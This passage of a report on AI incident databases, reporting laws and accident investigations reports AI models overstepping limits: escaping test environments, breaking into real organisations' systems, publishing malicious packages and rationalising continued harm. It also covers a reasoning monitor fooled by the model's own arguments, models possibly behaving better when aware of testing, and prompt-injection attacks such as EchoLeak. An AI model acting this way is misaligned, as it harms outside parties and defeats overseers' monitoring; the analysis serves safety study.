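
In the same study, the records gave the date when the harm began for only 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents. Where a record had both this date and the database's own date for the incident, the database's date was a median of 117 days later.

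#### AI agents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a newer collection that covers AI agents, systems that act through tools such as email, web browsers and code. It is based on a search of 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. The search found 602 candidates, and merging duplicates left 487 records, each backed by a quotation from a source. The registry separates real harm from demonstrations that harm is possible. A coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, which the registry counts as real harm. It classes an emailed attack that made Microsoft's Copilot leak data as a demonstration, because the sources documented no harm to a customer.

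| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability or threat disclosed by researchers or companies | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 184 records (38 percent) involved real harm, but that figure depends mainly on how many discoveries by researchers the registry includes. Kumar and colleagues say this and warn against using the records to estimate failure rates. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24 percent involved real harm. Without the ten websites that supplied the most records, the share would be 40 percent.

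The registry's most useful feature for accident records is its separate field for the AI system's role. The system acted in 380 records and was the target in 69. In another 36, a person acted on its output, and in two, someone only elicited a response from it. A crash database with the same field could separate crashes in which an AI system steered the car into a barrier from those in which the driver followed its bad directions.

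A single curator assigned or settled the labels. The second reviewer could see the first set of answers, so the second review does not measure independent agreement. The team's employer sells security products for agents, which the team acknowledges in the paper as a conflict of interest.

### Why the causes are often guesses

On 5 December 2018, fumes from a can of bear repellent sent 24 workers at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey to hospital. Town spokespeople first said the can had fallen off a shelf, and officials later blamed a robot, according to VICE's *24 Amazon Workers Hospitalized After Robot Punctures Bear Spray In Warehouse*. The AIID entry still contains both versions, and its CSET fields for the nature of the problem and the level of autonomy are marked unknown. Allmendinger and colleagues classified the incident as a lack of robustness in an AI system, based on a sentence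 about "an automated machine".

CSET's "unknown" is the better answer. A robot might have gripped the can too hard because a vision model misjudged its shape, or a fixed-path machine might have run over a can that someone had dropped. Only the first would be an AI failure. A reporter outside the warehouse could see the ambulances and interview officials, but would have needed the machine's logs and design documents to tell these explanations apart.

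Software that labels news stories tends to fill such gaps with assumptions. In OECD's *Tesla Factory Robot Attacks Engineer, Causing Serious Injury* (2023), the machine-written explanation describes the robot as "likely AI-enabled or automated", although the two are very different. The summary adds that someone had mistakenly left the robot active during maintenance. If so, the robot may have been carrying out its normal programmed movements. The three entries on the Chinese factory robot also give different accounts of the cause. One gives improper tuning as the cause, another describes an attack on the robot's operators, and the third cites press mentions of algorithmic control as evidence of AI.

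The GMF scheme deals with this problem more openly, by labelling what experts infer as "potential". Pittaras and McGregor accept in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* that outsiders seldom know the exact causes. A system's goal is nearly always known and its technology often is, but experts usually have to infer the technical failure. A researcher who counts the failure labels without separating "known" from "potential" would present those inferences as findings.

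The annotation method can also spread errors from one incident to another. Annotators can look up similar past incidents and their labels when news reports lack details, which helps keep the labels consistent. But if the first annotator wrongly guesses that a delivery robot hit someone because of poor training data, later annotators may apply the same guess to other robots, making that cause look common.

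The agent registry has similar gaps. The sources for 390 of its 487 records do not show how any safety controls performed, and Kumar and colleagues could not establish the level of tool access for any record. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* reports that the older databases also lack details, such as a system's version number. According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Incident view* page, the underlying reports vary in quality and detail.

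### Harms that no regulator has a form for

The best argument for these databases is that many of their incidents would otherwise have no public record. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a graduate student who had asked for help with an assignment to "please die", which frightened the student for more than a day. Hospitals had no injury to code, employers had no work-related case to log, and the CPSC's authority over chatbots is doubtful. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. An injury form could not describe that harm, or most of the fraud and fake videos that now make up much of the AIID.

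McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains why better-informed organisations have not taken over the job. Companies know most about their own failures, but a candid written account of a harm could be used against them in court. That risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar cases pending. Governments find it easier to collect reports of security flaws, which companies also want fixed, than records that could make powerful firms liable for damages. Some laws now require reports of the most serious AI incidents, but they leave out cases like the student's, and the reports mostly go to authorities and are not published.

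This is a strong defence of collecting the stories. Even a single well-documented case can show that a kind of harm is possible. But the defence doesn't make the causes given in the entries more reliable, and it is weakest for physical accidents, where other records often exist. An accident investigator's file on the Volkswagen death would be far more useful than 27 news stories. The databases' totals are also a poor basis for estimating trends. However, the incidents involving the student and the Turkish news sites would probably not have been recorded without news reports.

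## Laws that require AI incidents to be reported

A few recent laws require AI companies to report certain incidents to a government office. The European Union's AI Act has two such requirements, one for high-risk AI systems and one for the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained using more than 10^26 computing operations.

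| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers, and sometimes the organisations using the system | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| In effect from | Probably December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Causal wording | "directly or indirectly leads to" | Same | "results in", "resulting from" or "causing" | Same as California |
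| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Who receives it | National product safety authorities | EU AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Public access | None required | None required | Yearly summary only | None required |

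### High-risk systems and Article 73

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it serves one of a list of sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, or if it is a safety part of certain regulated products. Article 73 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to report any "serious incident" in the EU. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

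- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This is the contribution test with a high severity threshold. The provider has two days to report an infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases.

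Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, explains that the deadlines start once the provider knows of the incident and has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider that is slow to investigate the cause can therefore argue that its time has not started. The Act makes this argument harder for deaths, because a suspected link is enough. The provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later. Until it has told the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

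Hardly any providers have had to file these reports yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it may formally have kept its original date. But it covers only high-risk systems, which are defined by rules in Chapter III. If those rules are also postponed, providers have nothing to report until the new dates.

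Companies also lack final guidance on what the terms mean. According to DLA Piper (2025), industry has broadly criticised the definition as vague. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance and a reporting form in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The draft narrows some terms: for example, whether property damage is serious depends partly on how permanent it is. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none appears to have been published.

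### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The AI Act's reporting duty for general-purpose models is already in force. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the Commission, "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

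A voluntary code of practice defines "undue delay" in days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta has declined and must show in some other way that it complies with the law. The code uses the same periods as Article 73 and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). A developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

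These reports must describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause. California requires much less. Under SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

A short statement about an incident may not contain enough information to find its cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used among the information needed. For example, if an AI agent emails a customer's bank details to a stranger, the log might show that the agent had just read a web page containing hidden instructions to do so. A short statement could leave this out.

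Even the developer may be unable to determine what caused an incident. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the problem.

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident" and lists four kinds:

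1. someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
3. the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke this

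The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through means such as biological weapons or autonomous cyberattacks. Only the fourth kind of incident requires no actual harm.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. An early version tied incidents to much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the act into line with California's law but left its deadline shorter, at 72 hours. Illinois has followed with SB 315, which has the same deadline. Both take effect in January 2027.

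Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting duty outside the EU, California and New York as of May 2026. However, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists both China and the EU as already having a mandate for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The difference may be due to whether China's rules are counted as AI-specific. Illinois has clearly added a reporting duty since May, but it is uncertain whether any other country has adopted one.

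### The first reports

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the AI Office, but California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). OpenAI had lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone.

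The following month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

It's less clear what OpenAI reported about another incident. In May 2026, thousands of its agents allegedly ignored instructions, took over a German website and used it as a message board. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) says the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published 11 days later, says OpenAI had not reported the website incident.

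Both accounts seem to come from the same remarks by a Commission spokesman, who may have been talking about the Hugging Face report. The filing would settle this, but it isn't public.

If OpenAI did report the website incident, it may have done more than the law required. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and property damage was far from serious. In a third case, OpenAI filed no formal report. Independent researchers alleged that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this, and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks. According to Euractiv, these choices suggest that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" quite narrowly.

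It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). One likely reason is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they go on the market. A company could test a new model for months before release, when nobody yet knows what it will do. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face hack but that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty.

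*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. The Commission would already have known this if the reporting duty covered every such incident and companies had complied.

No official summary exists yet either. California's emergency office must send the state legislature an anonymised report on the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page lists none as filed. That report may well omit the Hugging Face hack, because the hack was not a critical safety incident.

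### How the EU duty fits with sector rules

Article 73 of the AI Act avoids some double reporting by narrowing the duty to report where another EU law already requires reports. For medical devices, the Act requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries are reported through the device reporting system instead. The same limit applies to stand-alone high-risk systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

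If a French hospital had used the program that overlooked a tumour on a mammogram, the program's maker would report the patient's harm under the device rules. If the program also missed tumours more often in one ethnic group, and this broke EU equality law, the maker would have to file a separate report under Article 73. This division loses little information about injuries, since the device rules also cover incidents that might have led to serious harm. But a count of Article 73 reports would contain almost no medical injuries, so treating it as a total for high-risk AI would badly underestimate the harm.

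The AI Act exempts vehicles from most of its rules, including the reporting duty in Article 73, because vehicles have their own approval laws. If a driverless taxi killed someone in Munich, any duty to report the crash would have to come from vehicle law.

Other reporting requirements still overlap. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents affecting the security of products with digital elements, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. If a hacker took over a high-risk factory robot and injured someone, the manufacturer could have to report the security breach and the injury separately, while the employer reported the same accident to a workplace regulator. The reports would usefully contain different facts, but a researcher could easily count one accident three times.

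### Three invented events

The table applies the laws to three events in 2029, when all the postponed EU rules should be in force.

| Event | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factory robot's vision system overlooks a worker, and the robot's arm crushes him to death | Report within 10 days, if the vision system is high-risk | Report only if a model with systemic risk contributed | Report only if loss of control of a frontier model caused the death |
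| A chatbot encourages a user to harm herself, and she is seriously injured | No report, because an ordinary chatbot is not high-risk | Report within 15 days, if the model has systemic risk and led to the injury | Almost certainly no report |
| An AI system wrongly orders a power plant's cooling pump to stop, and an engineer overrides it in time | No report, because there was no disruption | No report, because there was no harm | No report, unless a frontier model had deceived its developer |

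#### The crushed worker

Whether Article 73 applies to the first event depends on what the vision system was for. If it was meant to stop the arm when someone came near, it was a safety component and could well be high-risk. If it only helped the arm find car parts, it probably wasn't high-risk, and the death would not have to be reported under the AI Act.

The answer could also depend on machinery law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the July amendment also changed the EU's Machinery Regulation. If that change takes AI in machinery out of the AI Act's high-risk rules, Article 73 would not cover the death, regardless of what the vision system did.

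#### The chatbot user

Article 55 covers the second event in principle, but the developer can only report an injury it knows about. Suppose the woman was using a companion app that a small firm had built on OpenAI's model. The small firm has no duty under Article 55, and OpenAI might never learn what happened after she closed the app. The code requires developers to tell such firms and their users how to report incidents, but it can't require the firms or users to report them.

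If OpenAI did find out, it would still have to decide whether its model had "indirectly" led to the injury. The user may have been ill for years before she opened the app. In California, her lawyer could argue that a chatbot that acts against its safety training is out of its developer's control, but that would be a very broad reading of the phrase.

#### The power plant

The third event is in none of the columns because the engineer reacted quickly. It might not have been reportable even if she had been too late. A six-hour blackout is serious, but the definition also requires the disruption to be irreversible, and the power would have come back.

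Hennis found the term "near miss" three times in the code of practice and nowhere in the AI Act itself. Under the code, developers have to consider near misses when they identify risks, for example, and reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks have become unacceptable. These requirements apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a near miss alone does not trigger a report to the AI Office.

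### Should the triggers be broader?

Industry groups objected even to the narrow triggers. Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) reports that Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association complained that California's bill had "vague disclosure and reporting mandates" that would add to companies' operational burdens. This objection is weak against the reporting duty that California adopted, which applies to a handful of developers and did not require a report on the Hugging Face hack. It is stronger against a broad duty that would also cover small firms without a compliance department.

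Companies also worry about liability. To reassure them, the code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has made the same point. These statements may persuade a company to report a doubtful case, though an injured person's lawyer could still use the facts in the report.

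Noise is a more serious problem. Mengesha and colleagues estimated about 4 million harmful conversations about suicide and self-harm for 2025. If each one had to be reported, a regulator would receive about 11,000 reports a day, more than it could investigate. The few that revealed a new kind of failure would be very hard to find.

But the same estimate is also the best reason not to rely on narrow triggers alone. Most of those conversations probably led to no documentable injury, so few would qualify as serious incidents, and the regulator would never learn how common they were. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the EU definition excludes many harms that people would ordinarily consider serious. A severity threshold also applies to each event separately. If scheduling software gave 2,000 warehouse workers mildly sore wrists, no single case would reach the threshold, though the total harm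 could exceed that of one broken arm.

Regulators could deal with both problems by asking companies to report severe incidents individually and quickly, and to send periodic totals for the rest. US employers already report injuries to OSHA in both ways. A chatbot developer could send the AI Office a quarterly count of the conversations it flagged for self-harm, along with the total number of conversations, so the office could calculate a rate.

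California already requires large frontier developers to send it quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, which sets a precedent for regular filings. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, urges the state to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. Collecting totals for less serious incidents would go beyond that recommendation.

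Such totals would depend on what each company's monitoring picked up. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38 percent of the incidents. A developer with poor monitoring would report fewer incidents than a careful competitor, as already happens with carmakers' crash reports. Regulators would need to check how each company counted its incidents before comparing the totals.

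## Investigations of single accidents

Investigators of a single accident trace the harm back to its causes using machine logs, design documents, interviews and tests. This can take months or years, so few accidents are investigated this way. But it can establish why a machine did what it did, which an injury code or a news story rarely can.

### The driverless forklift in Washington State

In December 2015, a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water bottling plant. Investigators from the state's Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) programme, which studies workplace deaths to prevent similar ones, described the accident in *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018).

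The forklift navigated by laser, using reflectors placed around the warehouse. If its sensors detected something in its path, it stopped and sounded an alarm. The manufacturer's manual instructed workers to press an emergency stop before removing the obstacle. Someone then had to reset the forklift by hand. If workers didn't press the emergency stop, the forklift started moving again as soon as the path was clear.

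Strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets, stuck to the forks and set off the alarm. The investigators believe this led to the death in four steps:

1. A strip of plastic hung in the sensors' field, and the forklift stopped with its forks raised.
2. The coordinator bent or knelt under the forks to pull the plastic out, without pressing the emergency stop.
3. He was outside the area the sensors covered, so once the plastic was gone they detected no obstacle.
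4. The forklift resumed its task, lowered its forks and crushed him against its wheel cover.

Nobody reported seeing the forks come down. A colleague found the worker slumped over the forklift, which then started moving again before the colleague could stop it. The investigators inferred the rest. They call their data preliminary and say their account is not a final determination of the cause.

They recommended that employers put the manufacturer's safety requirements into their own written procedures, train workers in them and do spot checks. They also cited a state rule against letting anyone under the raised part of a powered truck. Claims Journal reports that the plant bought long-handled cutting tools so workers could remove plastic from a distance.

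All these measures change what employers and workers do. They do not include having the manufacturer extend the sensors' field under the forks or require a manual restart after every stop, though either change would probably have protected a worker who forgot the rule.

An injury coder would record only the crushing injury, the part of the body, the type of contact, the forklift as the source and perhaps the plastic as the secondary source. The same codes would apply if a human driver had lowered the forks onto the man without looking. They would not show that the forklift had no driver, that it restarted by itself or that false alarms were common.

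Investigations can also show that automation had nothing to do with an accident. In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*, Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe two injuries involving remote-controlled machines called "demolition robots". In one, the operator bumped his controller against the machine while moving a cable, and the machine pinned him to a wall. A keyword search for "robot" would find both this case and the forklift death, but only the forklift acted on its own, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that it had learned anything or used AI.

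### The automated test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under automated control killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate companies or decide legal liability, completed its inquiry in November 2019. NTSB investigators could follow the software's decisions to a fraction of a second using the car's data.

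| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle again and recognised that a collision was imminent |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

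The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. It therefore detected her in plenty of time but did not predict that she was walking into the car's path.

The gap between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds was a one-second delay that Uber had programmed before emergency action, because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. Uber relied on the human operator to deal with emergencies and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving. In simulations by Volvo, that braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

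The operator was looking down at a phone streaming a television show and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn, and it seldom checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at its operators.

The board found that the operator, distracted by the phone, failed to monitor the road and the system, and it named this failure as the probable cause. It also listed three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture: the company did not adequately assess safety risks, did not oversee its operators effectively, and did too little to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not sufficiently oversee testing.

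The statement of cause does not mention the software's classification errors, although investigators documented them in detail. This makes some sense for a prototype, because everyone expected the software to make mistakes and the operator was there to catch them. But people are known to be poor at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene, so relying on their constant attention is itself a design weakness. The board partly accepted this by criticising Uber's lack of measures against complacency.

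A coder would classify this death as human error from the statement of probable cause, but as an AI failure from the table. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber and charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Anthropic's inquiry into its own models

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, and in August it found a fourth. In these tests, the models had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional company. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access.

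Anthropic's explanation changed as it examined the records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), it judged the events "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. The harness is the software that surrounds a model in a test, and alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems to the operational one.

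Anthropic published the full assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, on 9 September. It concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, continuing with the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also said its July claims about what the models believed had been too strong, because it had based them only on what the models wrote.

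#### What the records showed

The company had the models' written reasoning and a log of every action. It could rerun a model from any point in the log, ask it questions or change the evidence it was given. It also used interpretability tools, which are meant to read information from a model's internal activity.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet it had reached as a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified real systems in its reasoning for only about 1 percent of its actions.

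A mistaken belief does not fully explain the model's behaviour either. Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. This raised the share of replays in which the model mentioned that possibility from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet reliably stopped the original plan.

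A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when it appeared right before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it appeared three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that a kind of momentum contributed to the biased reasoning.

The other two models that Anthropic studied closely had different problems. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often.

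An internal research model eventually recognised a real company and stopped by itself, which Anthropic had presented in July as an encouraging sign. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

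#### The limits of investigating oneself

Anthropic had far better records than an outsider would, but it also chose the methods, decided what to publish and had an obvious interest in the result. The September assessment is more critical of the models than the July one, which is some evidence that this interest did not determine the conclusions. Outsiders can check only part of the September assessment because Anthropic released just one of the transcripts.

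The written reasoning is also an imperfect record, because models do not always write down everything that affects their actions, and it can mislead investigators. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads models' reasoning, but it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning contained a convincing argument that everything was simulated. The interpretability tools gave weak signs that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state, but these tools can produce false explanations. Anthropic also relied heavily on language models to classify the results and could not check all their answers by hand.

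Even with full access to the models' training, Anthropic did not find a single root cause. Its first search also missed the records containing the fourth incident. Staff found them while collecting material for METR, an independent research organisation that had agreed to investigate. METR was to have access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, but does not appear to have published its findings yet.

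An outside investigation can have the same problem if the company sets its terms. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, studied only 18 days of activity in their inquiry into the OpenAI hack and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. The NTSB's inquiry into the Tempe crash had no such restriction, so it was able to include Uber's management in its explanation.

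Independent investigators can also interpret similar evidence differently. In a separate incident, Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better in later tests. One explanation is improved training. The other is that the newer models were more aware of being tested, in which case they might behave no better outside a test.

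### Whether California's reporting duty applied

The intrusions almost certainly did not meet the definition of a "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53. They did not cause the kinds of harm that three of the definition's four categories require. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta triggered the law. But the state official quoted by Mission Local spoke only about OpenAI, so there is no known official ruling on Anthropic's case.

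The fourth category also depends on facts that only an investigation can establish. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the OpenAI hack to argue that the law requires a company to report only once it has the information the report is supposed to produce. Anthropic's case supports this argument. SB 53 allows 15 days to report, but Anthropic published its full assessment 47 days after identifying the first three incidents, and by then it had changed its mind about the cause.

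### A framework for incidents involving AI agents

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for such an inquiry. It draws on the study of human error in fields such as aviation, and treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes. System factors, such as training, make a failure more likely. Contextual factors, such as a misleading web page, trigger it in a particular case. Last comes a cognitive error, in which the agent fails to notice something, misunderstands it, makes a bad decision or carries out an action badly. "Cognitive error" refers to visible flaws in behaviour and does not imply that an agent has a human-like mind.

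The table applies the framework to the Mythos 5 incident, which happened after Ezell and colleagues published it.

| | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they include | Training, standing instructions from the developer, the code around the model | The task, the tools and the information available | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action |
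| The Mythos 5 incident | A tendency to biased reasoning, of unknown origin | Open internet access, and instructions that said there was none | Treating real systems as simulated, and continuing despite signs of possible harm |
| Most useful records | System documentation, change logs, logs from the surrounding code | User prompts, material the agent read, details of its tools | The model's reasoning, responses and actions |

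The reasoning and action logs help with all three kinds of factor. Investigators who want to replay an incident, as Anthropic did, also need access to the same version of the model.

Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, an emailed attack that made Microsoft's Copilot leak data. Without these records, no one can tell from the public information whether the model failed to recognise the email's hidden instructions as hostile or recognised them and obeyed anyway. The first failure would call for better detection, and the second for training the model to refuse.

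Companies may delete the necessary logs before an investigation begins. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic normally kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let some customers opt out of storage entirely. The fourth Claude incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. If it had happened in a customer's account under the 30-day rule and nobody had flagged it, Anthropic would probably have deleted the log by March.

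Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep full logs for an initial period, extend that period if an investigation is needed, and keep logs longer for agents that do riskier work, such as handling money. Incident reports could include redacted logs. This would protect privacy reasonably well, but investigators would still depend on the developer to keep the originals.

### Why detailed cases say little about frequency

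Investigations are much more useful for learning how an accident happened than for estimating how often such accidents happen. According to Claims Journal, the FACE database contained only two other robot deaths, from 1984 and 2001. Layne found 41 robot deaths between 1992 and 2017, so the database covered about one in twenty of them.

Investigators also tend to choose severe or novel cases. The Tempe crash caused the first known death of a pedestrian hit by an automated test car, which made it well worth studying but unrepresentative. Automated cars in reported crashes were often hit from behind, which a reader of the Tempe inquiry alone would not learn.

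A developer's logs can provide a total to compare with the number of failures, but that total should include only runs in which the failure was possible. The July review by Anthropic found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but the company did not say how many of those runs had open internet access. In the British tests, where the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two rates come from different tests and are not directly comparable, but the gap shows how much the rate depends on whether the counted runs had internet access.

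Replaying an incident is another way to estimate how often a failure would recur in the same situation. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet. These figures also do not measure how often a model would encounter such a situation in ordinary use.

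### When several causes share one label

All three investigations found several causes, and in each case removing just one of them might have prevented the harm.

| | What the machine or model did | What people did | What the organisations did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift | Restarted once the plastic was gone | The worker reached under the forks without pressing the emergency stop | The investigators called for clearer procedures, training and checks |
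| Tempe | Failed to predict the woman's path | The operator watched a phone, and the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk | Uber disabled the Volvo's braking and supervised its operators poorly, and Arizona did too little to oversee testing |
| Claude tests | Explained away evidence that the systems were real and continued | Staff missed the open internet connection | Anthropic and its testing partner did not monitor the runs closely enough |

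This is a good reason to avoid a single "AI-caused" label. That label implies the remedy is a better model, but a sealed network would have prevented the Claude intrusions, and working emergency brakes would probably have saved the woman in Tempe. A "human error" label is no better, because it would leave the forklift's automatic restart and Uber's one-second delay in place.

One objection to listing causes is that nearly every accident has several, and a company can use a long list to play down its own product's part. Anthropic's July report stressed the open internet connection and said that many factors had contributed. That was true, but the replays later showed that the model would go ahead despite strong signs that it might do real harm. So a list of causes is of limited use unless investigators also test how much each one mattered.

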